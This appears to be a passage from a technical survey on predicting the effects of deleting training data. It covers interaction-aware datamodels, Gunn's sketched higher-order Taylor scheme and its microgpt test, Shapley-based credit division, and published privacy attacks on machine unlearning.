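For squared loss, removing k copies of an example with leverage h (its share of the curvature) changes a linear prediction by their summed influence divided by 1 − kh. Each 4 in the toy dataset has leverage 1/4. The summed influence of both is −1, and dividing by 1 − 2/4 gives the correct change of −2. If an example has 200 copies with a leverage of 0.004 each, kh is 0.8 and the summed influence is only a fifth of the true change.

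The leverage correction, which divides each example's influence by 1 − h, also makes group deletions exact in linear regression if the deleted examples affect the model in unrelated directions. With 200 copies of the same example, however, the correction raises the estimate by only 0.4 percent, when the estimate should be five times as large. The corrected predictor is still additive, so it can't account for the other copies deleted at the same time.

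Koh and colleagues prove that, in special cases such as removing copies of a single example, the true effect stays within a limited multiple of the prediction, and that stronger regularization narrows the range. They also construct counterexamples in which the relationship fails, so the high correlations are not guaranteed in general. They leave open why the correlations are so high on real datasets.

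They still found the sums useful for comparing natural groups. In a language dataset written by crowdworkers, a worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples the worker contributed. Such comparisons only require a ranking, so a consistent underestimate does little harm.

Additivity can also hold in neural networks when the deleted examples are related, as it did in tests of datamodels and Datamodel Matching on groups of similar images. So additive methods may still work on some realistic requests, despite the objection. But the objection does show that success on random subsets is no evidence about a particular related group, which has to be tested separately.

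A failure of additivity is also hard to fix. Gunn points out that once the coefficients are as good as they can be, more computation can't reduce the error further.

### Adding interactions

A predictor without this limit needs terms for combinations of examples. It can't include all 2ⁿ of them, so recent methods assume some structure in how examples interact.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, start from the problem that additive scores can count near-duplicates several times. They score a set of training examples by how much removing it would increase a simplified, probabilistic version of the network's uncertainty about a test input. Suppose the simplified model's training data consists of two copies of one input, the test input is the same, the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1. Removing one copy increases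 the uncertainty by 0.34 nats, a unit of entropy, and removing both increases it by 2.65 nats.

The score thus reflects the fact that the second copy replaces the first. But for a given set of inputs, it doesn't depend on the training labels, so although it measures lost information, it doesn't predict the retrained model's output.

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, predict the usefulness of a set T of pretraining texts, up to scaling, as

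Σ_{i∈T} a_i − λ‖Σ_{i∈T} u_i‖².

Here a_i is the relevance of text i on its own to a target task, u_i is the direction in which it moves the parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Expanding the square gives a term −2λ⟨u_i, u_j⟩ for each pair of texts. Two texts are therefore worth less together than the sum of their separate values if they move the parameters in the same direction, and can be worth more if the directions are opposite.

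The formula comes from a lower bound on how much one training step improves the target loss. The first sum is a linear estimate of the improvement, and the penalty accounts for the curvature of the loss. In practice, Min and colleagues replace the parameter directions with short summaries of the network's activations and errors, and tune the weights of the penalty terms on separate development tasks.

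GRASP was tested by retraining a language model with 50 million parameters on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens. Across five benchmarks, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.361 with the retrained results, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. Once the summaries were ready, scoring 100,000 subsets took about five seconds. GRASP also computes the separate scores differently from the other methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the interactions. GRASP ranks subsets on a standardized scale and would need further calibration to predict an actual loss.

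Pairwise terms can describe two duplicates but not three. With a_i = 3/2 and λ‖u_i‖² = 1/2, the GRASP formula gives the correct values of 0, 1 and 1 for no copies, one copy and two copies, but for three copies it gives 0 instead of 1. No other choice of numbers would help, because a quadratic that equals 1 for one, two and three copies must also equal 1 for none.

The tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues can handle any number of copies. In the simpler version, the predictor is a sum of R products,

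Σ_{r=1}^R ∏_j (a_rj + b_rjw_j),

with one factor for each group j of training examples. The number of parameters is only 2R times the number of groups, but each product can involve all the groups at once. Ten duplicates need just two products, because the model is correct unless every copy is missing:

f(w) = 1 − (1 − w_1)(1 − w_2) ⋯ (1 − w_10).

The other version, called a tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per group. The results depend on the order of the groups in the chain and are best when interchangeable groups are next to each other.

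Heidari and colleagues tested both versions on small transformers that had to do three additions in a row, modulo 31. For each of two necessary steps, the 24 training groups included three interchangeable ones that taught it. The table shows errors on new random subsets, relative to the variance, and errors in predicting the effect of deleting all three groups that taught one step. The deletion errors are in units of log-probability and come from datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets.

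| Datamodel | Random subsets, 512 fitted | Random subsets, 1,024 fitted | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Additional training runs hardly help the linear datamodel. Its error on joint deletions rose slightly, from 2.56 with 256 subsets to 2.74 with 1,024, while the tensor train's error fell from 2.61 to 1.40. This agrees with Gunn's point that more computation can't remove an additive predictor's error. Joint deletions remain difficult even for the tensor train, which misses only 7 percent of the variance on random subsets. Its error of 1.40 in log-probability is a factor of four in probability.

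A smaller task with 12 groups reproduces the duplicate example in a trained network. Each of three necessary steps had two interchangeable groups, so removing any one group left the training data unchanged and every leave-one-out effect was exactly zero. Heidari and colleagues used different methods to choose four groups that should train a good model. The groups chosen using leave-one-out scores covered all three steps in 10 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for random choice. The figure was 65 percent for the linear datamodel and 100 percent for both the tensor train and a model with interactions of up to three groups.

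These tasks were built to contain strong interactions, and the advantage was smaller on other tasks. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on facts about sports and music, the sum of products explained 67 percent of the variance on new subsets, compared with 58 percent for the linear datamodel. On a news classification task, the best method depended on the number of subsets, and simpler interaction models often did better than the tensor networks.

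Reducing a nonlinear datamodel to one score per example, as the LDS requires, can discard the interactions it has learned. Heidari and colleagues prove that a predictor that sums fixed scores is additive, however those scores were obtained. Suppose a datamodel represents the two duplicates perfectly, and each copy's score is its average contribution over the two orders in which the copies could be added. The first copy contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each scores 1/2. The sum predicts a loss of 1/2 for deleting one copy, although the original datamodel correctly predicted no loss. To use the interactions, a developer has to query the fitted function directly with the deletion set.

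That function accepts only the groups that the developer defined before training the models. If the artist's 200 pictures are spread over several groups, no input corresponds to deleting only those pictures. Making each training example its own group would solve this, but no one has yet fitted a tensor network datamodel to anything close to a million examples.

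## Predicting deletions with higher-order derivatives

Gunn's data deletion scheme, published in April 2026 and revised in June, handles individual examples and needs no retrained models, unlike the tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues. It uses the first derivative of f, as influence functions do, and also higher derivatives, which describe how examples interact.

### The Taylor series around full training

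Let v = **1** − w list how much weight each example has lost, so that v = 0 is full training and v = **1**_D deletes the set D. The Taylor series of f around full training is

f(**1** − v) = f(**1**) + Σ a_i v_i + Σ b_ij v_i v_j + Σ c_ijl v_i v_j v_l + …,

where each sum runs over all choices of examples. The first-order coefficients a_i are the influence function values with the sign reversed. For a deletion, every product that involves an example outside D is zero. If D has d members, the prediction therefore adds up d coefficients of first order, d² of second order, and so on.

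For the mean of 0, 0, 4 and 4, the first-order coefficient a_i is −1/2 for each 4 and +1/2 for each 0. The second-order coefficient is −1/8 for two 4s or a 4 paired with itself, +1/8 for two 0s, and zero for a 0 and a 4. To predict the mean after deleting both 4s, we add two first-order and four second-order coefficients to the original mean of 2, which gives 2 − 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

| Highest order used | one 4 deleted | both 4s deleted | both 4s and one 0 deleted |
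|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.344 | 0.25 | 0.844 |
| Retrained mean | 1.333 | 0 | 0 |

Each additional order multiplies the error by the deleted share of the data, which is a quarter, a half and three quarters in the three columns. The predictions therefore converge quickly for small deletions. For example, deleting a hundred 4s from a thousand numbers, half of them 0 and half 4, lowers the mean by 0.2222, and the first-, second- and third-order predictions are 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222.

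A second-order expansion is enough for the example of two duplicates, which no additive predictor could handle. In terms of v, the formula is 1 − v_1v_2, which correctly gives no change for deleting one copy and a drop of 1 for deleting both. With ten copies, the formula is 1 − v_1v_2⋯v_10, so an expansion that stops before the tenth order predicts no effect for any deletion.

The difficulty is that n training examples require n^r coefficients at order r. With a million examples, there are 10¹² second-order coefficients and 10¹⁸ third-order ones. Gunn notes that large AI models may have trillions of training examples, so even the second-order coefficients would be far too many to store.

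### Storing random projections

A random projection replaces a long list of numbers with a few random combinations of them. For the n first-order coefficients a_i, precomputation chooses a random list ψ of n numbers whose squared magnitudes add up to 1, and stores the single number Σ a_iψ_i. Given a deletion set D, the prediction algorithm multiplies this number by n and by the sum of ψ_j* over all j in D, where the star marks the complex conjugate.

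The result is a noisy estimate of the sum of the a_i over D. It is correct on average because ψ_iψ_j* averages to zero when i ≠ j and to 1/n when i = j, so the contributions of examples outside D cancel. Averaging over many random lists, which Gunn calls directions, reduces the noise.

The same idea works for the n^r coefficients of order r. Gunn's main technical contribution is a way to get a random combination of them directly from a training run, without computing them all first.

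### Training on polynomials

Suppose example i has training weight 1 − zψ_i, where z is a symbol with no particular value. From the first step onward, each model parameter is a polynomial in z instead of a number. The computer stores the polynomial's coefficients, adds and multiplies polynomials wherever it would normally add and multiply numbers, and drops every power of z above some limit s.

The two-step run on the four numbers shows how this works. It starts at θ = 0 with steps of size 1/16. To keep the arithmetic short, let only one of the 4s have a weight that depends on z, namely 1 − z. The first step gives θ = 1 − 0.5z, and the second gives

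θ = 1.5 − 0.625z − 0.0625z².

Setting z = 1 deletes the 4 and gives 0.8125, exactly the result of repeating both steps without the 4. Without the last term, the prediction is 0.875, the same as with unrolled differentiation.

This choice of direction answers only one deletion request and takes longer than retraining. With a random direction, in which every example's weight depends on z, the coefficient of z² in the output is Σ b_ijψ_iψ_j. This is a random combination of all n² second-order coefficients, and the run produces it without computing any of them separately. The coefficient of z³ does the same for the third order. Call the coefficient of z^r in the output f_r. The estimate of the order-r term for a deletion set D is then

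n[r] · f_r · (Σ_{j∈D} ψ_j*)^r,

where n[r] is the binomial coefficient C(n + r − 1, r), the number of distinct coefficients of order r if the order of the examples doesn't matter.

We can replace non-polynomial functions, such as exponentials, with their Taylor series around the current value. Multiplying two truncated polynomials takes on the order of s log s operations, so a run in one random direction, which we call a sketched run, is slower than ordinary training by about that factor. It moves forwards through training, so unlike MAGIC it does not have to recover earlier states in reverse order.

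### Why the directions are complex

A case with two examples shows why the random numbers ψ_i have to be complex. Suppose f(**1** − v) = v_1², so the second example has no effect. A sketched run gives f_2 = ψ_1². Since n[2] is 3, the estimated effect of deleting the second example is the average of 3ψ_1²(ψ_2*)², which should be zero.

If the ψs are real, this is a product of squares and can't be negative. Its average is zero only if one of the two numbers is always zero, but then no run would detect an interaction v_1v_2. For random real directions of length 1, the average is 3/8, and Gunn shows that no distribution over real directions works. With complex numbers, the square of ψ_2* points in every direction of the complex plane equally often, so the average is zero. A training weight such as 1 − (0.3 + 0.4i)z has no meaning as an amount of data, but the arithmetic is still valid.

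To make a prediction, the algorithm adds up, for each direction, the random numbers that belong to the deleted examples and raises the sum to each power from 1 to s. The directions do not need to be stored, because a pseudorandom function can regenerate any ψ_j when needed.

### Choosing the measurement later

So far, the sketched run has included the measurement φ, but in the artist's case the developer doesn't know φ in advance. Gunn therefore stops each run at the trained parameters and stores them as polynomials. When someone later asks about a particular φ, the prediction algorithm evaluates φ on these polynomials, which yields exactly the f_r that a run including φ would have produced.

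In the two-step example, precomputation stores 1.5 − 0.625z − 0.0625z². If the measurement is θ², the algorithm squares this polynomial and drops the powers above z², which gives 2.25 − 1.875z + 0.203z². At z = 1 the prediction is 0.578, while the true value is 0.660. Keeping the z³ term would raise the prediction to 0.656. In the artist's case, the algorithm computes the probability of the picture x once per direction, with polynomials in place of parameters.

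Estimating the retrained parameters first and then applying φ would be less reliable, because the parameters can be much harder to predict than the measurement. In Gunn's example, training makes the parameters extremely sensitive to the data, but φ cancels this sensitivity, so a deletion hardly changes the measurement.

### The stability condition

The scheme is accurate if the high-order coefficients are small enough for two purposes: the terms above order s must be negligible, and the random estimates of the terms up to s must not be too noisy. Gunn measures the size of the coefficients of order r by their Frobenius norm ‖T_r‖, the square root of the sum of the squares of all n^r of them. He calls f α-stable, for some function α, if

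‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

for every positive number B and every order r from 1 upwards. If α(B) is finite for all B, the norms shrink faster than any exponential.

If moving the weights a distance B from full training, to real or complex values, changes f by at most α(B), then the same inequality holds for the operator norm. This norm is the largest value the order-r term takes along any direction of length 1. The Frobenius norm is at least as large and can be much larger. For example, if the second-order term is 0.001 · Σ v_i² with a million examples, the operator norm is 0.001, but the Frobenius norm is 1, because it is the square root of the sum of the million squared coefficients.

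Stability therefore requires that the output not change too much as the weights move, and that its sensitivity be concentrated in relatively few combinations of examples.

### The theorem and its constants

Gunn's Theorem 2 takes an error level ε and a failure probability δ. For any deletion set of d examples and any measurement for which f is α-stable, it guarantees that the prediction is within

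ε · α(4√d)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Here √d is the distance between full training and the deletion, and the factor of 4 comes from the proof. Precomputation takes longer than ordinary training by a factor of order log(1/δ)/ε², ignoring further logarithmic terms in 1/ε. The same factor applies to storage relative to one model, and to prediction relative to ordinary inference plus reading D.

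The factor does not depend on the number of training examples or parameters, although α may. The accuracy also has no fixed limit, unlike that of additive predictors, because f does not need to be replaced with a simpler function.

The proof gives explicit formulas for the number of orders s, the number of directions k, and a third number m. The last is needed because a few directions occasionally produce extremely large estimates, and Gunn could not prove that a plain average of all k is reliable. His algorithm instead divides the estimates into m groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. He suspects that the plain average would do. The formulas are

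s = log₄(2/ε), m = 8 ln(2s/δ), k = 16m/ε².

They follow from bounds on two errors. Dropping the terms above order s changes the prediction by at most α(4√d)/4^s, and the noise adds at most √(4m/k) · α(4√d), except with probability 2s·e^(−m/8).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, rounding up gives s = 3 and m = 52, so k is 16 · 52/0.01 = 83,200. The rounding makes k larger than necessary, and about 29,000 directions would satisfy the two bounds. Each direction requires a separate training run, so the number of runs is in the same range as the 300,000 networks in the main datamodel experiment on CIFAR-10. The sketched runs can be used for any measurement and any deletion set, but they are slower, because multiplying two polynomials with terms up to z³ takes ten complex multiplications, or about forty real ones.

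If each run took 8 GPU-days, as for a minimally usable text-to-image model, 83,200 runs would take over 1,800 GPU-years, even if the polynomial arithmetic took no extra time. They would also need as much storage as about half a million ordinary models, since each run stores three complex numbers per parameter. Under the theorem, precomputation is only a constant factor slower than training, but that constant is far larger than a developer would consider reasonable.

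In the experiment described below, Gunn used 500 directions and took their plain average. The theorem gives no guarantee for this setting. With 520 directions in 52 groups of ten, the proof would limit the error to about 0.65 · α(4√d), instead of 0.1 · α(4√d).

### No guarantee for four numbers

For the mean of 0, 0, 4 and 4, the Frobenius norm at order r is 2^(1−r)/√r, so the first three norms are 1, 0.354 and 0.144. The norms decay only exponentially, roughly halving with each order. Multiplying them by B^r therefore gives a bounded sequence if B is at most 2 and an unbounded one if B is larger, which makes α(B) infinite for B > 2.

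The reason is a singularity at a distance of exactly 2 from full training, where all four weights are zero and the mean is 0/0. The theorem's guarantee depends on α(4) for a single deletion and on α(4√2), about α(5.66), for deleting both 4s. Both values are infinite, so the guarantee gives no useful bound, even for a single deletion.

The scheme still works here. The Taylor series converges to the right answer for both 4s, and by Gunn's variance formula, 500 directions would estimate each of the first three terms with a standard error of at most 0.08. So stability is sufficient but not necessary for accurate predictions.

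If training instead stops after two gradient steps, θ is a quadratic polynomial in the weights and has no singularities, and α(B) is the larger of 0.90B and 0.15B². For one deleted 4, α(4) is 3.6, so with ε = 0.1 the error is at most 0.36. The deletion actually changes θ by 0.69, so the guarantee is weak but no longer empty.

More data also helps. With n numbers, half of them 0 and half 4, the singularity is at distance √n, and α(B) equals 2B/√n up to that distance. The condition 4√d ≤ √n means the theorem covers deletions of up to a sixteenth of the data.

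A finite bound can still be too loose to be useful. If someone deletes ten 4s from a thousand numbers, α(4√10) is 0.8, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of 0.08, even though the deletion moves the mean by only 0.02. Limiting the guaranteed error to a tenth of the effect would require ε = 0.0025, and the formulas would call for over 140 million directions.

The bound is pessimistic. In this case about 5,000 directions would typically be enough, which is still five times the number of training examples. The noise is hard to avoid because every direction mixes the effects of all n examples, while the request involves only a few. If all examples matter equally and the deleted ones push the output the same way, the noise is about as large as the effect until k reaches roughly n/d.

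For 200 pictures among a million, n/d is 5,000. The artist may need fewer directions, because these 200 pictures are suspected of affecting x more than the average training image does. For a typical example with a tiny effect, a scheme with a fixed absolute error would return mostly noise.

### The microgpt experiment

Gunn tested the scheme on microgpt, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy published in 2026 as a single Python file. It learns to generate first names one letter at a time. By default, it has one transformer layer and 4,192 parameters, and it uses a training file of 32,033 names, according to Kartones's *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*. Each of the 1,000 training steps uses one name, so a run covers less than 4 percent of the file, according to *Andrej Karpathy · microgpt.py · Animated Explainer*. Only about 1,000 training examples can therefore affect the model.

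Gunn made two changes to the standard version, both of which make training smoother:

- The optimizer, Adam, divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. He raised the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ and moved it inside the square root. A square root has no Taylor series at zero, and this change keeps the number under the root away from zero. Ilyas and Engstrom made a similar change for MAGIC.
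- He replaced the activation function ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and has a sharp corner there, with GELU, a similar function without the corner.

The first part of the experiment measured stability. The average of n[r] · |f_r|² over random directions equals ‖T_r‖², so each sketched run gives a rough estimate of all the norms. Gunn computed these estimates for orders r up to 100, using the loss on a different random training name for each direction. The norms fell faster than exponentially. When they are written as powers of ½, the exponent seems to grow faster than r^(3/2), while the theorem only requires it to grow faster than r.

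This is encouraging, but we can't conclude from 100 orders that α(B) is finite for every B. Like most language models, microgpt turns scores into probabilities by dividing by a sum of exponentials, and for complex inputs that sum can be zero. So f may have a singularity somewhere, as the mean does. A singularity far enough away would not affect the guarantee, because the proof uses α only at 4√d.

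The second part tested the deletion of a set D, the 18 training names containing the letter "x", and measured the loss on the name "max". Gunn reduced the weight of the 18 names from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.1, retrained the model each time, and compared the true losses with exact Taylor approximations. The linear approximation was not accurate enough, but higher-order ones were.

Gunn then repeated the comparison with the sketched scheme, using 500 directions and orders 1 to 3. The higher-order predictions were again more accurate than the linear one, even though the noise increased with the order. The third-order sketch did better than the exact third-order series, which he attributes to chance.

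This deletion is harder to predict than a random one because the model could learn about "x" only from these 18 names, and as long as some of them remain, each can partly replace the others. The need for higher orders fits the earlier examples with duplicates. The test is also closer to the artist's request than tests on random subsets, which are used to evaluate most attribution methods.

But this result covers only one deletion set and one measurement in a model with a few thousand parameters, and Gunn calls the experiments "extremely minimal". They are also too small to show a saving in computation, because with about 1,000 relevant examples, retraining without each one in turn would take about as much computation as the 500 slower sketched runs. The scheme would be worthwhile only if k could stay near 500 while the number of examples grew to millions.

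Whether it could depends on how α changes with model size and the amount of data, which Gunn did not try to measure. For a mean, α shrinks as data are added, but there is some reason to expect the opposite for neural networks, since Schioppa and colleagues found that even the first derivative grows faster than linearly with the number of training steps. If the higher derivatives grow in the same way, α could be enormous after a million steps. It would be fairly easy to measure α, because a few sketched runs give a rough estimate of the norms without retraining any models.

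### Later work

Gunn presented the scheme in a talk on 28 May 2026. The talk's abstract describes stability as a simple assumption that appears fully compatible with learning powerful models. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the microgpt experiment and no test on a larger model.

The only clear later use of Gunn's scheme is by Chen and colleagues, who thank him for discussions and adopt one component of it. After each backward pass, they have a list of n influence values for some combination of queries. They run training forwards with the training examples' weights shifted slightly along that list, and record the first-order change in the final parameters. Multiplying this change by each query's gradient gives the inner product of the list and that query's influence function.

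This is effectively a sketched run with s = 1, but with a chosen direction instead of a random one. A real direction works at first order because the problem with products of squares begins at second order. But the method lacks the two properties that distinguish Gunn's scheme, since it predicts no interactions and requires the queries in advance.

Gunn argues that his approach would be new even without higher-order derivatives, because no earlier method for deep learning both allowed measurements to be chosen later and had a proven error bound. MAGIC gives an exact first derivative but requires a backward pass for each measurement. If a sketched run takes about as long as a backward pass, using 500 directions would take less computation than MAGIC for more than 500 measurements, but would add noise that MAGIC doesn't have.

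Higher-order terms would probably help more on some tasks than on others. Chen and colleagues also measured how well the exact first derivative ranks the effects of random deletions. On CIFAR-10, its LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the deleted share rose from 1 to 5 percent, which leaves room for second-order terms to help. For the language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both sizes, so the linear prediction was already almost perfect.

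## What a correct deletion prediction leaves unsettled

Suppose a data deletion scheme returned the exact value of f(**1** − **1**_D) for every deletion set and every measurement, as the table of retrained means already does for the numbers 0, 0, 4 and 4. A developer using it would know what each deletion does, but people usually ask about training data to decide something else, such as whom to pay or whether a withdrawal has protected anyone.

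### Dividing the credit

Suppose two people each contributed a copy of the same picture, and the model needs only one copy to produce x. Perfect predictions would show that deleting either copy alone leaves x unchanged, but the two people would still need a rule for splitting any licence fee.

The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group effort. Imagine starting with no training data, adding the examples one at a time in random order, and retraining after each addition. The Shapley value of example i is the average change in f when i is added, taken over all n! orders:

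Sh_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(**1**_{S∪{i}}) − f(**1**_S)).

Here S runs over every subset that does not contain i, and the factor in square brackets is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Each of the two duplicates adds 1 if it comes before the other and 0 if it comes after, so each averages one half.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among training examples that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total effect of the data. Two examples that always make the same difference get the same share, and an example that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a measurement is the sum of two others, each example's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. These conditions are plausible, but they are principles of fairness, so no retraining experiment could confirm them.

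Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, note that much work supports the Shapley value for training data but that some researchers prefer other rules, such as the least core. The least core divides credit so that the worst-treated group falls as little as possible below what it could achieve alone. Like the Shapley value, it gives each duplicate one half. The two rules differ when the model produces x only if it has seen a certain photograph and at least one of two identical captions. From the same deletion predictions, the Shapley value gives 2/3 of the credit to the photograph and 1/6 to each caption, while the least core gives all of it to the photograph.

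The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. If one person contributes one copy of a picture and another contributes nine, dividing by picture gives them 1/10 and 9/10, while dividing by person gives them half each. The Shapley value also requires a value for the empty dataset, where the mean is undefined. If we set it to 0, each 4 in the toy dataset gets about 1.72 and each 0 gets about −0.72. If we set it to 2, they get about 1.22 and −1.22.

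A perfect data deletion scheme would supply every number needed to apply rules that assign each participant a share, such as the Shapley value, except the value for an empty training set. For a measurement between 0 and 1, about 3,000 random orderings of the participants, with two predictions each, would estimate one participant's share to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. However, the Shapley value gives equal weight to subsets of every size, so the predictions must also be right for nearly empty training sets. The predictions Gunn asks for would not be enough, because they cover only small deletions.

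### Finding the set to delete

Before asking for a prediction, the artist has to find the pictures that make up D. This is easy if the pictures carry the artist's name. Without such a label, the artist has to pick D out of about 10⁸²⁵ possible sets of 200 examples from a million.

The effects of single deletions may not show which larger set of deletions would raise the error most. Cianfarani and Cohen analyse a setting in which the data consist of groups of identical examples. The best possible model memorizes the label of every group it has seen and guesses on the rest. Deletions therefore have no effect until the last copy in a group is gone, and then the error rises by half of that group's share of the population. To raise the error most with k deletions, one must find the groups with the largest total share that have at most k copies between them. This is the knapsack problem, which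 has no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

For example, suppose k is 10, one group has 6 copies and a share of 30 percent, and two others have 5 copies and 24 percent each. Deleting the largest group does the most damage per deletion, but it leaves too few deletions to remove another whole group, so the error rises by only 15 percentage points. Deleting the two smaller groups raises it by 24 points.

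The result also depends on what the searcher knows. Cianfarani and Cohen consider two equally common groups and a deletion budget equal to the expected size of one group. A searcher who can count the copies deletes the smaller group and succeeds about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for one who has to guess which group is smaller. In their image classification experiments, deletion requests guided by the Shapley value did clearly more damage than random ones, although Cianfarani and Cohen prove that such requests are not always the best.

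An incomplete D can also hide a causal link. If D contains all 200 of the artist's own files but a fan has posted a copy of one of them, the scheme may correctly predict that deleting D would not change the probability of x. The artist might then wrongly conclude that the work had no effect on x. A paraphrase of a deleted text can cause the same mistake. Imitators are a harder problem, because their pictures would not exist if the artist had never painted. A deletion scheme only describes the existing dataset with files removed, so it can't describe a world in which other people made different pictures.

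The best reply is that a fast scheme makes it practical to test many candidates. Suppose removing data can only make x less likely. An investigator can begin by deleting a large set, such as everything that looks or reads remotely like the artist's work. If x remains likely, one prediction is enough to rule out every subset of the candidates. If x disappears, the investigator restores the examples one at a time, deleting an example again whenever its return brings x back. For 10,000 candidates this takes 10,000 predictions, and it ends with a deleted set from which no example can be restored without bringing x back.

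This procedure finds both copies of a duplicated picture, which deleting one image at a time would miss. It may not find the smallest set, and if some data make x less likely, one pass may not be enough. The attribution methods that rank training images can supply the candidates. But the first query deletes a large part of the data, so the predictions must be accurate even for deletions that large.

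### Comparing models before and after a deletion

Gunn warns that data deletion can harm privacy and cites three papers that each describe a different way information can leak. The simplest is subtraction. Anyone who sees the mean of the four numbers fall from 2 to 4/3 when one person withdraws can compute 4 · 2 − 3 · 4/3 = 4, which is the number that person wanted removed. The second mean comes from exact retraining and would reveal much less on its own.

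*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an attacker can detect that a record was deleted by comparing a classifier's outputs before and after it is retrained without that record. The attacker can query both versions but can't see their parameters. The attacker first trains similar models on other data and retrains them with records deleted. The output probabilities from before and after these deletions are then used to train another classifier to tell deleted records from records that were never in the training data.

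The table compares this attack with an ordinary membership inference attack, which uses only the original model to infer whether a record was in the training data. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Target model and data | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult income data | 0.497 | 0.882 |
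| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The first two models leaked almost nothing until someone withdrew their data. The evidence is weaker for neural networks, because the attack on the MNIST network did little better than guessing and the two CIFAR-10 networks had memorized much of their training data. DenseNet classified 94 percent of its training images correctly but only 48 percent of new ones. Each target model also had only 5,000 training examples, so deleting one had a larger effect than it would in a large dataset.

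Some precautions weaken the attack. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten records at once, the attack's score for one logistic regression model fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Training with differential privacy lowered the score to about 0.5, with some loss of accuracy. Publishing only the predicted label lowered it to about 0.55, but a 2024 survey also called *Machine Unlearning* describes a later attack that needs only labels and works by adding small disturbances to the target record.

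The people who stay in the dataset may lose privacy too. Chen and colleagues found only a slight effect, with scores below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that users who request a deletion have usually seen the model both before and after it, which gives them a significant advantage in inferring whose data remains. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also finds increased risk to retained data in tests of five unlearning algorithms on six datasets.

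If a data deletion scheme were public, an attacker could make this comparison without waiting for a real deletion request. They could name someone's record as D, use the loss on that record as φ, and compare the predicted loss with the current loss. The developer would have to restrict access or add noise to the answers.

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) defend unlearning on this point by arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that use a model published before the request. This seems a reasonable reading of the law, but it won't help the person whose number was 4.

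### Removing the most exposed examples

A deletion can also expose other people when the attacker sees only the new model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used a membership inference attack to measure how exposed each training image was. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, a tenth of the dataset, and repeated the measurement on models trained on the rest.

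The attack was set to wrongly flag only 0.01 percent of images outside the training data. On the full dataset, it recognized 1.5 percent of the training images. It recognized 0.1 percent of the 45,000 images that would remain, so the expected rate after the removal was also 0.1 percent. The actual rate was 0.6 percent, about six times the expected rate.

Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Carlini and colleagues suggest that unusual images hide one another, and that removing the most unusual ones makes the next group stand out. For each of ten images that became much more exposed, they looked for the 25 removed images that mattered most. Removing just those 25 produced more than half of the increase in exposure caused by removing all 5,000. Duplicates also hide each other. For five images with near-copies, removing one or two copies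 raised the attack's advantage over guessing by 42 percentage points on average.

An attacker could use this to expose a particular person by requesting the deletion of selected examples. The effect is smaller for most targets. For ten randomly chosen images, removing the 25 most relevant examples raised the attack's advantage from 0.34 to only 0.42.

With a perfect deletion scheme, the developer could predict how one person's withdrawal would affect everyone else's attack score before carrying it out, because the score is a number computed from the model and so can serve as φ. If the withdrawal would expose other people, the developer would have to choose between honouring a valid request and protecting them, and the prediction doesn't settle which should come first.

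### Requests that depend on earlier models

Chourasia and Shah show that a deleted record can leak even if the attacker sees only the retrained model and the retraining is exact. In their example, the model is the sum of its training data, which is either −2, −1, 2 or −2, 1, 2. The attacker wants to know whether the middle number was −1 or 1. The developer publishes the sum, which is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The retrained model is therefore 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, which reveals the deleted middle number.

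In the first case only the 2 remains, and in the second only the −2. The attacker never sees the first sum or the requests, but knows how people react, so they can work out the deleted middle number from the final model. The leak comes from the choice of D, because the middle number influenced who else withdrew. Retraining can't remove that influence because it helped determine which data remain.

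Chourasia and Shah formalize this example as a theorem. They prove that an unlearning method can match retraining exactly, even when requests depend on earlier models, and still let an attacker who designs the requests identify a record deleted at step i with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3). The attacker needs only the model released after that step. At the tenth step, the probability is above 99 percent.

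An earlier paper, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), gave the first guarantees for such requests that apply to deep networks. According to Cianfarani and Cohen, it also showed that the guarantee of SISA, the method that retrains one shard at a time, can fail when requests depend on earlier models. But it still used retraining as its standard, and retraining can reveal the record, as the sum example shows.

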